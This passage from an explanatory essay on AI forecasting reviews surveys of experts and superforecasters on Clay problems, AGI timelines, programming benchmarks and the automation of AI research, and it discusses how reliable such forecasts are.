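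The dates also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues got 2047 when they asked about automating every task and 2116 when they asked about automating every occupation, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, 2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Clay problem. The median chance by 2030 was about 20% in both groups, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The forecasts were cautious partly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, said 40%, mainly because he took Hassabis's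 statement seriously.

The experts disagreed widely about the longer term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

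In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive, meaning roughly AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. The survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so the answers don't reflect any of AI's famous mathematical results of 2026.

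For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. When asked what would change their minds, eight mentioned progress in coding, and five mentioned proof that AI could do something at all, such as succeed in mathematics contests or discover a new algorithm. Most expected AI to get good at coding first and then at AI research, a path in which mathematics is not an essential step. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, likewise treat the automation of AI research, rather than mathematics, as the possible trigger for an intelligence explosion.

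In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies had watched earlier objections fail. But people who already expect it are also more likely to take jobs there, and the companies gain from exaggerating. Academics have the opposite incentive. One said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewees also weren't a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers on self-improving AI.

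Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to pass tests later than it did. It would be reasonable to move their dates for other tests earlier, but riskier to do the same for an intelligence explosion, which depends on things the tests don't measure, such as how much compute experiments need. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same news and many of them work for the same few companies.

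To set the factor in the Bayesian example, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of an explosion by, say, 2030 if a human-level creative AI mathematician appears by 2028, and the chance if one doesn't. None of these surveys asked for those estimates. AI could soon produce them cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Even perfect estimates would show only how strongly the appearance of such a mathematician predicts an explosion, not whether mathematical ability speeds up AI research.
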